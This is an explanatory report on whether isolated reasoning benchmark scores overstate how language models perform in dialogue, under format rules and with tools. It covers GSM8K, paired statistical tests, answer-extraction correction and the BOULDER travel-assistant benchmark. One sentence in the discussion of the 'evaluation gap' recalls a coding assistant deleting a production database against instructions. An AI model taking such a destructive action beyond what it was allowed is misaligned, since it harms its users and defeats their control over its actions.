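# Do isolated reasoning benchmark scores overstate how well language models reason in dialogue, under format rules and with tools?

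## What isolated scores measure and what embedded use adds

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, which researchers use to estimate how well a language model solves problems that take several steps. A language model is a program that generates text, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Usually, the tester sends the model one complete problem in a single message, compares the final answer in the reply with the known answer, and reports the share of matches as the model's accuracy.

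People seldom use models that way. The same sum or scheduling question comes up halfway through a conversation, with instructions about the reply's format, or in a program that lets the model query a database. In this report, the benchmark procedure is the isolated setting, and these other uses are the embedded setting. The gap is accuracy in the isolated setting minus accuracy in the embedded one, in percentage points. A model that solves 90 of 100 problems in isolation and 81 of the same 100 in a dialogue has a gap of 9 points, or 10% in relative terms. The gap can also be zero or negative, since some things a program adds, such as a calculator, should help.

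### From a word problem to a percentage

GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems, shows how isolated scoring works. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had people write the problems and set aside about 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a typical one: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many did she sell altogether? The answer is 48 + 24 = 72, and a reply counts as correct only if it ends in that number. This metric, exact match, gives no credit for sound steps before a mistake and no penalty for bad steps that happen to end in the right number, which Cobbe and colleagues note does occur.

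These problems were once hard for language models. Cobbe and colleagues estimated from the trend in their results that a model trained in the ordinary way would need about 10¹⁶ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to get 80% right, tens of thousands of times more than their largest model had. By July 2026 the problems had become easy. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested nine models on 200 of them, giving one complete problem per message. Scores ranged from 95.5% (Mistral Large 3) to 99.0% (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5), a difference of seven problems.

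*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly and has to be inferred from scores. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks with this inference in mind in *Measuring what Matters*. They split a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric. For GSM8K, these are multi-step mathematical reasoning, short word problems, and exact match. They judge GSM8K favourably as a measure of grade-school mathematics but are warier of treating its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". They also think it likely that test questions leaked into training data and raised scores over time, since models do worse on new problems of the same kind. Only 31.2% of the articles they reviewed compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

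### Why written steps help

A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It uses the whole sequence so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats. The probabilities depend only on that sequence and the parameters fixed in training. Putting a problem inside a dialogue therefore affects the answer by changing the tokens that come before it, without changing the model itself.

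Transformers, the design behind most current language models, compute each new token by passing through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations can follow one another in strict order. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer of fixed depth that answers at once can solve only a narrow class of problems, roughly those that break up into many small operations done side by side. If it can first write T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. In the example of Natalia's clips, once the model has written 24, that number is part of the input for everything after it, so the addition can start from there.

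The gain also depends on how many intermediate tokens the model may generate. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a number of tokens proportional to the input length adds a clear new ability, while a much smaller number adds very little. These theorems concern what some setting of the parameters could compute, and they do not guarantee that training will find that setting. But the one direct measurement in the original GSM8K work also found a benefit from intermediate steps. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. That model was small and weak by present standards, so the size of the drop is no guide to current ones.

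Visible reasoning is the steps a model writes out in its reply. Many current models also have a thinking mode, in which they write a separate reasoning trace before the reply. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Its trace reaches the answer, 21, after three divisions with remainder. According to the guide, thinking helps because a model answering in a single pass has no room to check a result or drop an approach that fails. Anthropic charges for the thinking tokens and counts them against the same length limit as the reply. On several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, developers cannot switch thinking off, although the model may still skip the trace when a request is simple.

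The gap between isolated scores and performance in embedded use depends partly on whether a model reasons in its visible reply or in a trace that comes before it. An instruction to answer in two sentences leaves almost no room for reasoning in the reply, but it need not shorten the trace.

### What comes with the problem in use

In most products, a system prompt comes before the user's message in the sequence. In it, the developer tells the model what role to play and what rules to follow. If the program offers tools, the sequence also includes a tool schema for each one, a structured description of a function that the model may call. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide gives the example of a weather function. Its schema gives the function's name, get_weather, describes its purpose, and lists its arguments, such as a location. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model writes a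 call with Paris as the location. The developer's program runs the function and sends back the result, such as 25 degrees, and the model then writes the reply that the user sees. The schemas go into the system message, where they take up room and use tokens. For accuracy, OpenAI suggests keeping the number of functions small, with fewer than 20 offered at the start of a turn (one user message and the model's reply).

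*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) prints one problem in both isolated and dialogue form. In the isolated form, a single prompt gives a list of trains and the time of sunset, 19:57, and asks for the departure time of the latest train that arrives before sunset. In the dialogue form, a system prompt makes the model a travel assistant for Cambridge. The user wants to go to London, the model calls a search function, the function returns the list of trains, and the model reports that it has found four. The user asks about sunset only after this. The isolated reply correctly picks the 17:59 train, while the dialogue reply recommends one that leaves at 19:59 and arrives at 21:27, after sunset. One chosen example doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows how much the context can change while the question stays nearly the same.

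Several things changed at once in that example. Earlier turns, including the model's own replies, stay in the sequence and can carry a mistake forward. The model has an assigned role, which may bring a conversational manner with it. It also has tools, so at each point it may either answer or write a tool call. Many systems add rules about length or form, such as requiring the reply to be valid JSON, a layout that other programs can read. Information may also arrive late. The users whom Tack and colleagues simulate, for example, state some conditions only after several turns, or change ones they stated before. Because these additions usually come together, a lower score in a dialogue doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

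### Three readings of one score

A reader can take a model's score of 99.0% on GSM8K to show that the model can solve such problems under good conditions, that it solves them reliably, or that a product built on it will solve them for users. These claims need different evidence.

A score of 198 out of 200 on multi-step problems is strong evidence of ability, because no model gets that many right by luck. The main reservation is that leaked questions may have been in the model's training data.

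Reliability is harder to judge from an average score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy cannot distinguish a system that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Suppose two models both score 80%, but the first solves the same four fifths of the problems every time, while the second has an 80% chance of solving each problem in every run. Over three runs, the first model solves 80% of the problems all three times. The second does so for only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), although it solves 99% at least once. The paper measures this consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on one task. The first model scores 1 and the second 0.36.

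Real models can succeed at a task on some attempts and fail it on others. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, asks every question ten times and counts a model as consistent on a question only if all ten answers are right, so a model can have 80% accuracy but 50% consistency. *Claw-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models carry out tasks with tools, made calls to simulated services fail at random, at rates from zero to 60%. As the failure rate rose, the share of tasks that a model completed at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share it completed all three times fell sharply. Even for the most resilient model, Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between the two shares grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points.

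This issue mostly disappears near the top of the scale. A model whose true accuracy is 99% must answer at least 97% of the questions correctly on all three of three attempts, because its failures can affect at most 3% of them. So for current models on GSM8K, the doubtful interpretation of the score is the one about products.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A score of 99.0% can therefore be right about a model's ability and still overstate what a tutoring chatbot built on it will do. The same report describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real use. Its explanations include outdated tests, leaked questions and narrow sets of tasks, all of which could produce disappointing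 products even if dialogue, format rules and tools did no harm. Failures in use are therefore poor evidence that these conditions make models reason worse. For example, Rabanser and colleagues recall that a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database against instructions, but that incident involved no comparison with the same task in isolation, which the claim would need.

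### The argument for overstatement

Kartáč and colleagues conclude that strong performance on traditional benchmarks may overestimate how robust models are in realistic interaction. Tack and colleagues say more bluntly that static, single-turn tests cannot reveal an ability that such interaction requires. The argument rests on four premises, and the following sections test each of them.

1. The two versions pose the same problem. If the dialogue version leaves out a condition or makes the question ambiguous, its lower score belongs to a harder problem. Kartáč and colleagues try to prevent this by supplying identical data in both versions and keeping the wording of the question as close as they can.

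2. Accuracy is lower in the embedded version. This calls for a paired comparison, in which one model gets both versions of every problem, and for enough problems to rule out chance. On a set of 200, a gap of two points is a net difference of four problems.

3. The embedding causes the drop. There are duller explanations. The scoring program may miss a correct answer in a chatty reply, a fact may go missing on its way through the conversation, or the model may hit a limit on tokens or tool calls before it reaches an answer. Bean and colleagues raise a related worry about benchmarks in general: about a fifth of those they reviewed require a set output format, which can itself be difficult for a model, and the score then mixes skill at formatting with the skill under test.

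4. The drop recurs in the models and tasks that people care about. A gap in a small model that answers train questions without a thinking mode is weak evidence about a large one that has thinking permanently on, or about medical advice.

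## When two versions pose the same problem

Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems in isolation and 65% of them in a dialogue. To attribute the drop to the dialogue, a tester has to check that both versions gave the model the same information and had the same correct answer, and that both tests used the same model, settings, token limit and scoring rule. Any of these can change without the tester noticing.

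### What has to stay fixed

Moving a problem into a dialogue means rewording it, which makes information easy to lose. One question that Kartáč and colleagues pose both on its own and in a dialogue asks for the order in which to visit several sights with the least walking, starting at a hotel and taking a taxi back. If the only sights are a museum 1 km east of the hotel and a park 2 km west of it on the same straight road, visiting the museum first means walking 4 km and visiting the park first means walking 5 km, so museum first is right. If the rewording leaves out the taxi, the visitor has to walk back, both orders are 6 km, and a model that picks the park first has made no mistake. Kartáč and colleagues had a language model paraphrase their dialogues, and an automatic check confirmed that every slot for a name or time survived. This check would miss a dropped taxi, so they also compared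 the meanings by hand.

The answer key can be wrong too. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles, including one in which pairs of people cross a river in a three-person boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that this puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs, yet the scoring program counted every reply to these unsolvable cases as a failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated the test with only solvable puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, although it had trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat. In a paired comparison, an impossible problem scores zero in both settings, which pulls the gap between them towards zero.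 An error in the key for only one version is worse because it changes the gap directly.

Two runs of the same model are not comparable if thinking mode is on in only one of them. Faults in the service that runs the model are harder to spot. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), a study of how to choose the best model for each query, sent the same queries to its models twice and notes that a temporary service fault during one run would look just like ordinary randomness in the answers. Alternating between the two versions of each problem, instead of running one whole set after the other, spreads such faults over both versions.

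An equal token limit can still affect the two versions differently if one needs a longer reply. In the Tower of Hanoi, another of the Apple puzzles, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Fifteen disks therefore need 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, far above a limit of 64,000 or 100,000. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials, and writing a well-known program is arguably easier than carrying out its steps.

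The limit doesn't explain all the failures. Most models in the Apple study failed before nine disks, and eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen attributes this to models cutting long answers short before reaching the limit. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. This supports the conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* that a lack of room was not the whole problem. A comparison of two settings should report how many replies hit the limit in each, then recalculate the gap without the problems where that happened.

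Using the same scoring rule for both versions can also distort the comparison, if the rule rejects correct answers more often in one of them. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested models on competition mathematics problems in free text and in set formats such as JSON. The first scoring program compared answers by fixed rules and rejected "10%" where the key had 10, and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the key had 3,5,7. The researchers then had a language model judge whether each answer was mathematically equal to the key. The judge accepted answers that the program had rejected in 3.3% of free-text replies and 10.5% of replies in Markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists. With the judge, the average gap between free-text and formatted scores fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points, so about a third of the original gap came from scoring.

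### Points and percentages

If a model scores 90% on the isolated version of a set of problems and 65% on the other version, the absolute gap is 25 points. This is the number of extra wrong answers per hundred questions, which is what matters to the people asking them. The relative gap is the share of the isolated score that the model lost, which here is 25/90, or 28%. A weaker model that falls from 40% to 15% has the same absolute gap but a relative gap of 62.5%.

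Relative gaps can mislead when guessing earns marks. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random gets about 25% right. A fall from 90% to 65% removes 25 of the 65 points that the model had above the guessing rate, or 38%.

### Counting the problems that change

Now take a smaller gap, on a test of 500 problems. The model solves 60 of them only in isolation and 30 only when embedded. The other 410 come out the same both ways, and they might divide like this:

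| | Right when embedded | Wrong when embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Right in isolation | 340 | 60 |
| Wrong in isolation | 30 | 70 |

Accuracy is 80% in isolation (400 of 500) and 74% when embedded (370 of 500), a gap of 6 points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could easily produce such a difference. It uses only the 90 problems whose outcome changed, because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, pairs with matching outcomes carry no information about a difference. If embedding had no effect on average, each changed problem would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. With b problems solved only in isolation and c solved only when embedded, the statistic is

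(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10.

By chance alone, it exceeds 3.84, the usual cut-off for significance, about 5% of the time, and exceeds 10 only about 0.2% of the time. A more cautious version subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which gives 9.3 here. When few outcomes change, testers can calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight of 20 problems and breaks one. Nine coin tosses split at least that unevenly 3.9% of the time, so the result is just within the 5% cut-off despite the small sample.

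Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 2.3 to 9.7 points with pairing, but would run from 0.8 to 11.2 if the tester treated the two sets of 500 results as unrelated samples. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that two models typically have to differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be significant without pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmark articles they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

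The 30 reversals, the problems that the model solved only when embedded, affect how strong the evidence is. A gap of 6 points could also come from 30 losses and no reversals, which gives a statistic of 30, or from 150 losses and 120 reversals, which gives a statistic of 3.3 and falls short of significance.

Reversals are also a reason not to attribute all 60 losses to the embedding, since a model's answers vary between attempts. In the two identical runs of *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, 221 of 4,116 outcomes (5.4%) changed. At that rate, about 27 of the 500 problems would change between two runs of the isolated version, with 13 or 14 going each way. This estimate is rough because it comes from a single pair of runs, and the number of changes per model varied from none to 32. A better approach is to run each version several times. Wang finds that in paired comparisons, the variation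 between a model's answers to one question usually exceeds the variation due to the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers reduces the first kind of variation but not the second.

Counting only the right answers that become wrong can overstate the drop in accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' study, about 24% of the answers that were right in free text became wrong when the prompt asked for a format, yet average accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 57.3%. Wrong answers that became right must have made up for most of the losses. The study took one answer per question at a setting that allows plenty of randomness, so some changes in both directions are probably noise.

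Other reversals have an identifiable cause. On logic puzzles, OLMo 3.1 32B, one of the models in the same study, guessed without any reasoning in 16% of its free-text replies. The required format prevented this by including a field for reasoning. The model did better with the format mainly because its free-text score was unusually low. A tester who looked only at the average gap would have missed this.

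### Reading answers from free text

In an ordinary dialogue, the tester can't ask the model to mark its final answer for a scoring program, because that format rule would change the setting being tested. Kartáč and colleagues instead use a second language model, Qwen3 30B, to parse each reply. They instruct it to extract one kind of value, such as a time or a total price. If a reply recommends the train at 7:59pm and mentions that it arrives at 9:27pm, the parser should extract 19:59. An ordinary program then compares this value with the correct answer. The parser's job is easier than a language-model judge's because it doesn't have to decide whether the reply is right.

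Kartáč and colleagues checked 5,760 extracted values by hand and found 95% to 99% of them correct, depending on the task. The figure was 93.5% for replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Extraction errors could easily account for a gap of a few points between two settings if they were more common in one.

To correct for them, the researchers use a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It combines a large set of cheap, imperfect labels with a small set of trusted ones. Here the cheap labels come from the parser and the trusted ones from people. The corrected accuracy is

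θ = (1/N) Σ Ŷᵢ − (1/M) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ).

The first sum runs over all N replies, and Ŷ is 1 if a reply is correct based on the parser's reading and 0 otherwise. The second runs over the M replies that people have also read, and Y is the same score based on the human reading. The first term is therefore the raw accuracy, and the second is the parser's average error.

Suppose the parser marks 600 of 1,000 dialogue replies correct, a raw accuracy of 60%. People check a random 100 of the 1,000 and find that the parser marked six correct answers wrong and one wrong answer correct. Its average error is (1 − 6)/100, or −5 points, so the corrected accuracy is 60 − (−5) = 65%. The 95% confidence interval combines the uncertainty in the raw accuracy and in the average error, and comes to about ±6 points. Using only the 100 hand-labelled replies would give about ±9.5 points. Using only the parser would give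 a narrower interval, ±3 points, but it would be centred on the uncorrected 60%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to language-model judges and proves that the corrected estimate is right on average for any N and M. However, the hand-labelled replies must be a fair sample of the rest, and parsing more replies does not reduce the uncertainty from having few human labels.

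Each setting also needs its own correction. If the isolated accuracy in the example is 90% and the parser makes no errors on isolated replies, the raw gap is 30 points and the corrected gap is 25. Kartáč and colleagues correct separately for every combination of task, model and setting, but each combination has only 30 hand-labelled replies. A parser that is right 97% of the time has about a 40% chance of making no mistakes in a sample of 30, and the formula would then treat it as perfect. Their averages over all eight tasks are more reliable, because those draw on 240 labels per model and setting.

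### Splitting a gap into parts

Once the gap is real, the next step is to find out which part of the embedding causes it. A control condition changes one part and leaves the rest alone. With invented figures, the 25 points might divide as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated problem | 90% | |
| Dialogue's wording, in a single message | 86% | −4 |
| Dialogue over several turns, without tools | 72% | −14 |
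| Full dialogue, with tools | 65% | −7 |

The second condition separates the effect of rewording the problem from the effect of spreading it over turns. Studies that reveal a problem piece by piece separate these effects by joining the pieces into one message. To isolate the effect of tools, the tester has to remove the tools but keep the data they returned. When Kartáč and colleagues remove the tool calls and schemas, they move the retrieved data into the system prompt, since otherwise the model would have no list of trains to choose from. But removing the schemas also shortens the prompt, and the researchers leave open whether any harm comes from a long prompt or from having to both reply and call tools.

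Format rules need another control because a developer can ask for JSON in the prompt and also block every token that would break the format. Lee and colleagues run a prompt that asks for the format with and without blocking, so any difference comes from the blocking. They leave out blocking without a request because it produces incoherent text. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of blocking when the prompt also asks for the format, which may differ from the effect of blocking alone.

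The same caution applies to the table, where the parts add up to 25 points only because each row starts from the one above. If the tester added tools to the isolated problem first, the score might fall by 1 point instead of 7, because tools might do harm mainly in long conversations. One remedy is to test a change in both directions, as Kartáč and colleagues do when they add turns to the isolated problem and, separately, merge the dialogue into a single message. If the two experiments give different results, the effect of turns depends on what else is present and can't be described by a single number.

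### Gaps and the validity of benchmarks

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability a test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues distinguish several aspects of it, including content validity (whether the problems cover all the important parts of the ability), ecological validity (whether the test is relevant to real settings) and discriminant validity (whether the score is independent of unrelated abilities).

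A reliable gap is mainly evidence that the isolated score has poor ecological validity, meaning that it was a poor guide to how the model does in that kind of dialogue. This risk is common because, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 53.4% of articles gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review covers nothing after 2024.

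A gap between the two scores is much weaker evidence that the isolated test fails to measure reasoning. The embedded score may be the less pure measure of reasoning, since it also depends on following format rules, keeping track of a conversation and deciding when to call a tool. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting slip doesn't count as a failure to reason. If a model can't repeat a departure time correctly in a dialogue, its wrong answers to harder questions there may have little to do with reasoning. The user still gets a wrong answer, but the developer would need to fix something other than the model's reasoning.

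The absence of a gap also doesn't prove that a benchmark is valid. If the questions leaked into the training data, a model might recall the answers in both versions. The impossible river puzzles would also show no gap, because every model would fail both versions.

Benchmarks are also used to rank models, and a gap between isolated and dialogue scores can leave the ranking unchanged. If every model loses 25 points in dialogue, the model with the best isolated score is still the best, although that score overstates how well it will do. The order changes when some models lose enough more than others. For example, a model that falls from 90% to 65% ends up behind one that falls from 85% to 80%.

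## Reasoning questions asked inside a travel-assistant dialogue

BOULDER is a benchmark of travel questions about train times and hotel bills. Kartáč and colleagues released it in March 2026 and published it that July at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Each reasoning problem appears twice, once on its own and once at the end of a conversation with a booking assistant. Most of the eight models in the March version answer the questions well in isolation, but the average score across all eight falls from 0.90 in isolation to 0.54 in dialogue.

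### How the benchmark builds its pairs

A program generates the problems from templates and a database of trains, hotels, restaurants and attractions in and around Cambridge. The database comes from MultiWOZ, an older collection of travel-booking conversations, and the researchers added details such as opening hours and first-class fares. Each of the eight tasks has 100 problems:

- Ticket price: the total fare for two to six passengers with different classes, discounts, and single or return tickets.
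- Hotel price: the total bill for a group in which some guests arrive or leave a day early or late.
- Last train: the departure time of the latest train that arrives before sunset.
- Train frequency: the average interval between trains in part of a day.
- Opening hours: which restaurants are open during a given period.
- Distance: how far a restaurant is from a hotel, given the coordinates of both in metres.
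- Direction: whether one place lies, for example, north of another.
- Walking order: the order in which to visit two to four attractions with the least walking.

Some of these questions need common sense as well as arithmetic. For example, if one of two guests in a double room leaves a day early, the price of the room stays the same. A program picks the names and numbers, so testers can generate new problems if the old ones leak into training data.

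The isolated version, called Baseline, is one message containing the question and the data in JSON. The Dialogue version starts with a system prompt that makes the model a travel assistant for Cambridge. The prompt specifies a friendly, polite tone, explains how to handle restaurants, hotels, attractions and trains, and comes with seven tools for searching and booking. Several turns of conversation follow, and the reasoning question comes last. A third version, Dialogue-concise, adds an instruction to be concise and conversational, using at most two short sentences.

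Templates supply everything in the conversation before the final question, including the assistant's messages, its tool calls and the data the tools return. The tested model writes only the last reply. Every model therefore gets the same conversation, and a wrong answer can't be the result of a poor search or an earlier mistake by the model.

### The last train before sunset

In one of the last-train problems, a traveller wants the last train from Leicester to Cambridge that arrives before sunset, on a day when the sun sets at 16:07. The trains arrive at 12:54, 13:54, 14:54, 15:54, 16:54 and later. The correct answer is 14:09, the departure time of the train that arrives at 15:54. Both versions of the prompt give the time of sunset, so the model only has to compare times.

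Given the problem in isolation, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the arrival times, noted whether each was before or after 16:07, and chose the 14:09 train.

In the dialogue version, where the question about sunset follows a search for trains, Claude recommended the 11:09 train, which arrives at 12:54. It said this was the only train that arrives before the 16:07 sunset, and that the next one "arrives at 13:54, which is after sunset". The reply had the right data but wrongly placed 13:54 after 16:07. A traveller who followed the advice would reach Cambridge three hours earlier than necessary.

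Claude's score on this task falls from 0.98 in isolation to 0.64 in dialogue. Kartáč and colleagues note that its mistakes tend to be cautious, like this one, while most of the other models recommend trains that arrive after dark. They consider the cautious mistake arguably less severe, but both are scored as wrong.

### From a reply to a score

For the two price tasks, the last train, directions and walking order, an answer counts only if it matches the key, with prices rounded to whole pounds. Distance and train frequency allow partial credit. If a reply is wrong by an amount E, its score is

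1 / (1 + E/k),

where k is 500 metres for distances and 5 minutes for frequencies. A perfect answer scores 1, an error equal to k scores 0.5, and larger errors bring the score towards zero. A reply without an answer counts as an infinite error and scores 0.

In one frequency problem, the model must work out how often trains run between 20:00 and midnight. When given the problem in isolation, Cohere's Command A found the 12 departures and divided 240 minutes by 12 to get 20 minutes. The correct answer is 19, because the first and last trains leave 210 minutes apart with 11 intervals between them. With the scoring constant k set to 5, an error of one minute scores 1/(1 + 1/5), or 0.83. In the dialogue version, Command A replied that it had no access to the information it needed, which scores 0. The choice of k affects the size of such differences, but the researchers report that the overall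 difference between the two settings remains statistically significant at much larger values.

The opening-hours task is scored more leniently, by precision, which is the share of recommended restaurants that really are open. A model isn't penalized for leaving out a valid restaurant. When asked which places were open from 15:30 to 19:30 on a Thursday, Claude wrongly said that La Mimosa was closed that day, but its reply counts as perfect by this measure because the two restaurants it recommended were open. The small gap on this task may therefore understate how much the dialogue harms performance.

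### Scores by model and by task

The March version covers eight models, two proprietary and six with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next token, and corrected the scores for errors made by the program that extracts answers from the replies. Each score in the table is the average of a model's eight task scores, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

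| Model | Isolated | Dialogue | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.88 | 0.37 | 51 |
| Command A 111B | 0.87 | 0.38 | 49 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.84 | 0.40 | 44 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.96 | 0.54 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.58 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 17 |

Isolated scores predict dialogue scores poorly here. Qwen3 30B scores slightly higher than Claude in isolation but 24 points lower in dialogue. Within the Qwen3 family, the gap between isolated and dialogue scores shrinks from 51 points to 27 as the models grow. But Command A, with 111 billion parameters, loses almost as much as a model with 4 billion.

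Gemini's 22-point gap is misleadingly small because the isolated prompt often led it to write Python code instead of solving the problem. In isolation, it scored only 0.33 on ticket prices and 0.63 on train frequency. Kartáč and colleagues report an overall isolated score of just over 0.70, which is lower than the average of its task scores. Gemini scored 0.81 on train frequency in dialogue, so its gap on that task is negative. Without those two tasks, its isolated average is 0.90 and its gap is 32 points.

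The version published in July adds a ninth model, but its abstract still reports a "substantial and consistent performance gap" and ranks the causes in the same order.

The tasks differ even more than the models do:

| Task | Isolated | Dialogue | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.00 | 0.22 | 78 |
| Walking order | 0.78 | 0.32 | 46 |
| Hotel price | 0.88 | 0.54 | 34 |
| Direction | 1.00 | 0.66 | 34 |
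| Ticket price | 0.84 | 0.50 | 34 |
| Last train | 0.94 | 0.64 | 31 |
| Train frequency | 0.85 | 0.64 | 21 |
| Opening hours | 0.93 | 0.83 | 10 |

Distance has by far the largest gap, although it needs only one application of Pythagoras' theorem and nearly every model scores perfectly on it in isolation. Two follow-up experiments, one removing unused tools from the prompt and the other adding a sentence that encouraged the model to think, each raised Claude's distance score in dialogue from 0.40 to 0.83, Command A's from 0.00 to 0.45 and Qwen3 235B's from 0.40 to 0.75. Since two unrelated changes produced the same jump in several models, something particular to the original run on that task may have held the scores down. Without distance, the average gap falls from 36 points to 30, and Claude's from 17 to 10. The gap is still large for most models, but for the best one it depends heavily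 on this task.

Each task score comes from only 100 problems with one reply per problem, so a change of a few points on one task may be due to chance. The averages are less affected by chance because they cover 800 problems per model.

### Requests for short replies

The two-sentence limit in Dialogue-concise often lowered scores only slightly compared with the ordinary dialogue, whose prompt doesn't mention length. There was little left to cut because the models already wrote much shorter replies in the ordinary dialogue than in isolation, where they usually worked through the problem in long chains of steps.

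The researchers added the limit only to the dialogue, so this result doesn't show that such a request is harmless elsewhere. When questions are asked in isolation, models do write out their steps, and the same two sentences of instruction might remove a good deal of that reasoning. For the dialogue, it is more important to explain why models shorten their replies even when no one asks them to.

### Taking the dialogue apart

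Kartáč and colleagues ran six variants that each change part of the isolated version or the dialogue. The table shows the average scores for the smallest model and the model with the best dialogue score.

| Version | Qwen3 4B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Isolated, with the assistant's role | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Isolated, spread over several turns | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Dialogue in one message, without tools | 0.72 | 0.84 |
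| Dialogue without tools | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Dialogue with an instruction to reason | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Dialogue with fewer domains | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Full dialogue | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Spreading the isolated problem over several conversation turns had the most consistent effect. Without tools or a travel-assistant role, all eight models still lost at least 12 points, and Mistral Small lost 30. Half of Claude's 20-point loss came from the opening-hours task, where its score fell from 1.00 to 0.25. That drop is hard to interpret because Claude scored 0.93 on the same task in the full dialogue.

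The conversion also changed more than the number of turns. The isolated prompt tells the model to "calculate" the average interval between trains. In the multi-turn version, the system prompt contains the data and a general instruction to answer the user's questions, and the user asks in ordinary words how often the trains run. Without an explicit instruction to calculate, a model could be less likely to work through the problem. The new turns also include short, chatty messages from the scripted assistant, and the model may continue in that style. An experiment with the same turns but a final question that says "calculate" would help to separate these effects.

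In the reverse experiment, the researchers merged the user's requests into a single message, and every model scored higher than in the full dialogue. This version also has no tools, so it is fairer to compare it with the tool-free dialogue. On that comparison, merging the turns raised scores by 6 points for Claude and Mistral Small, 8 for Gemini, 14 for Qwen3 235B and 21 for Qwen3 4B. Multiple turns therefore lowered scores in both experiments, but Mistral Small lost 30 points in one and regained only 6 in the other, so no single figure describes the effect.

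On the walking-order task, every model scored between 0.28 and 0.38 in the merged version, and Claude's score fell from 0.67 to 0.33. Models of such different strength rarely get such similar low scores, so the merged wording may have lost or blurred a condition, such as the taxi back to the hotel, though the researchers report no such fault. On the other seven tasks, the merged dialogue brought Claude and Qwen3 235B to within 5 points of their isolated scores, even though it kept the travel-assistant role and its long instructions.

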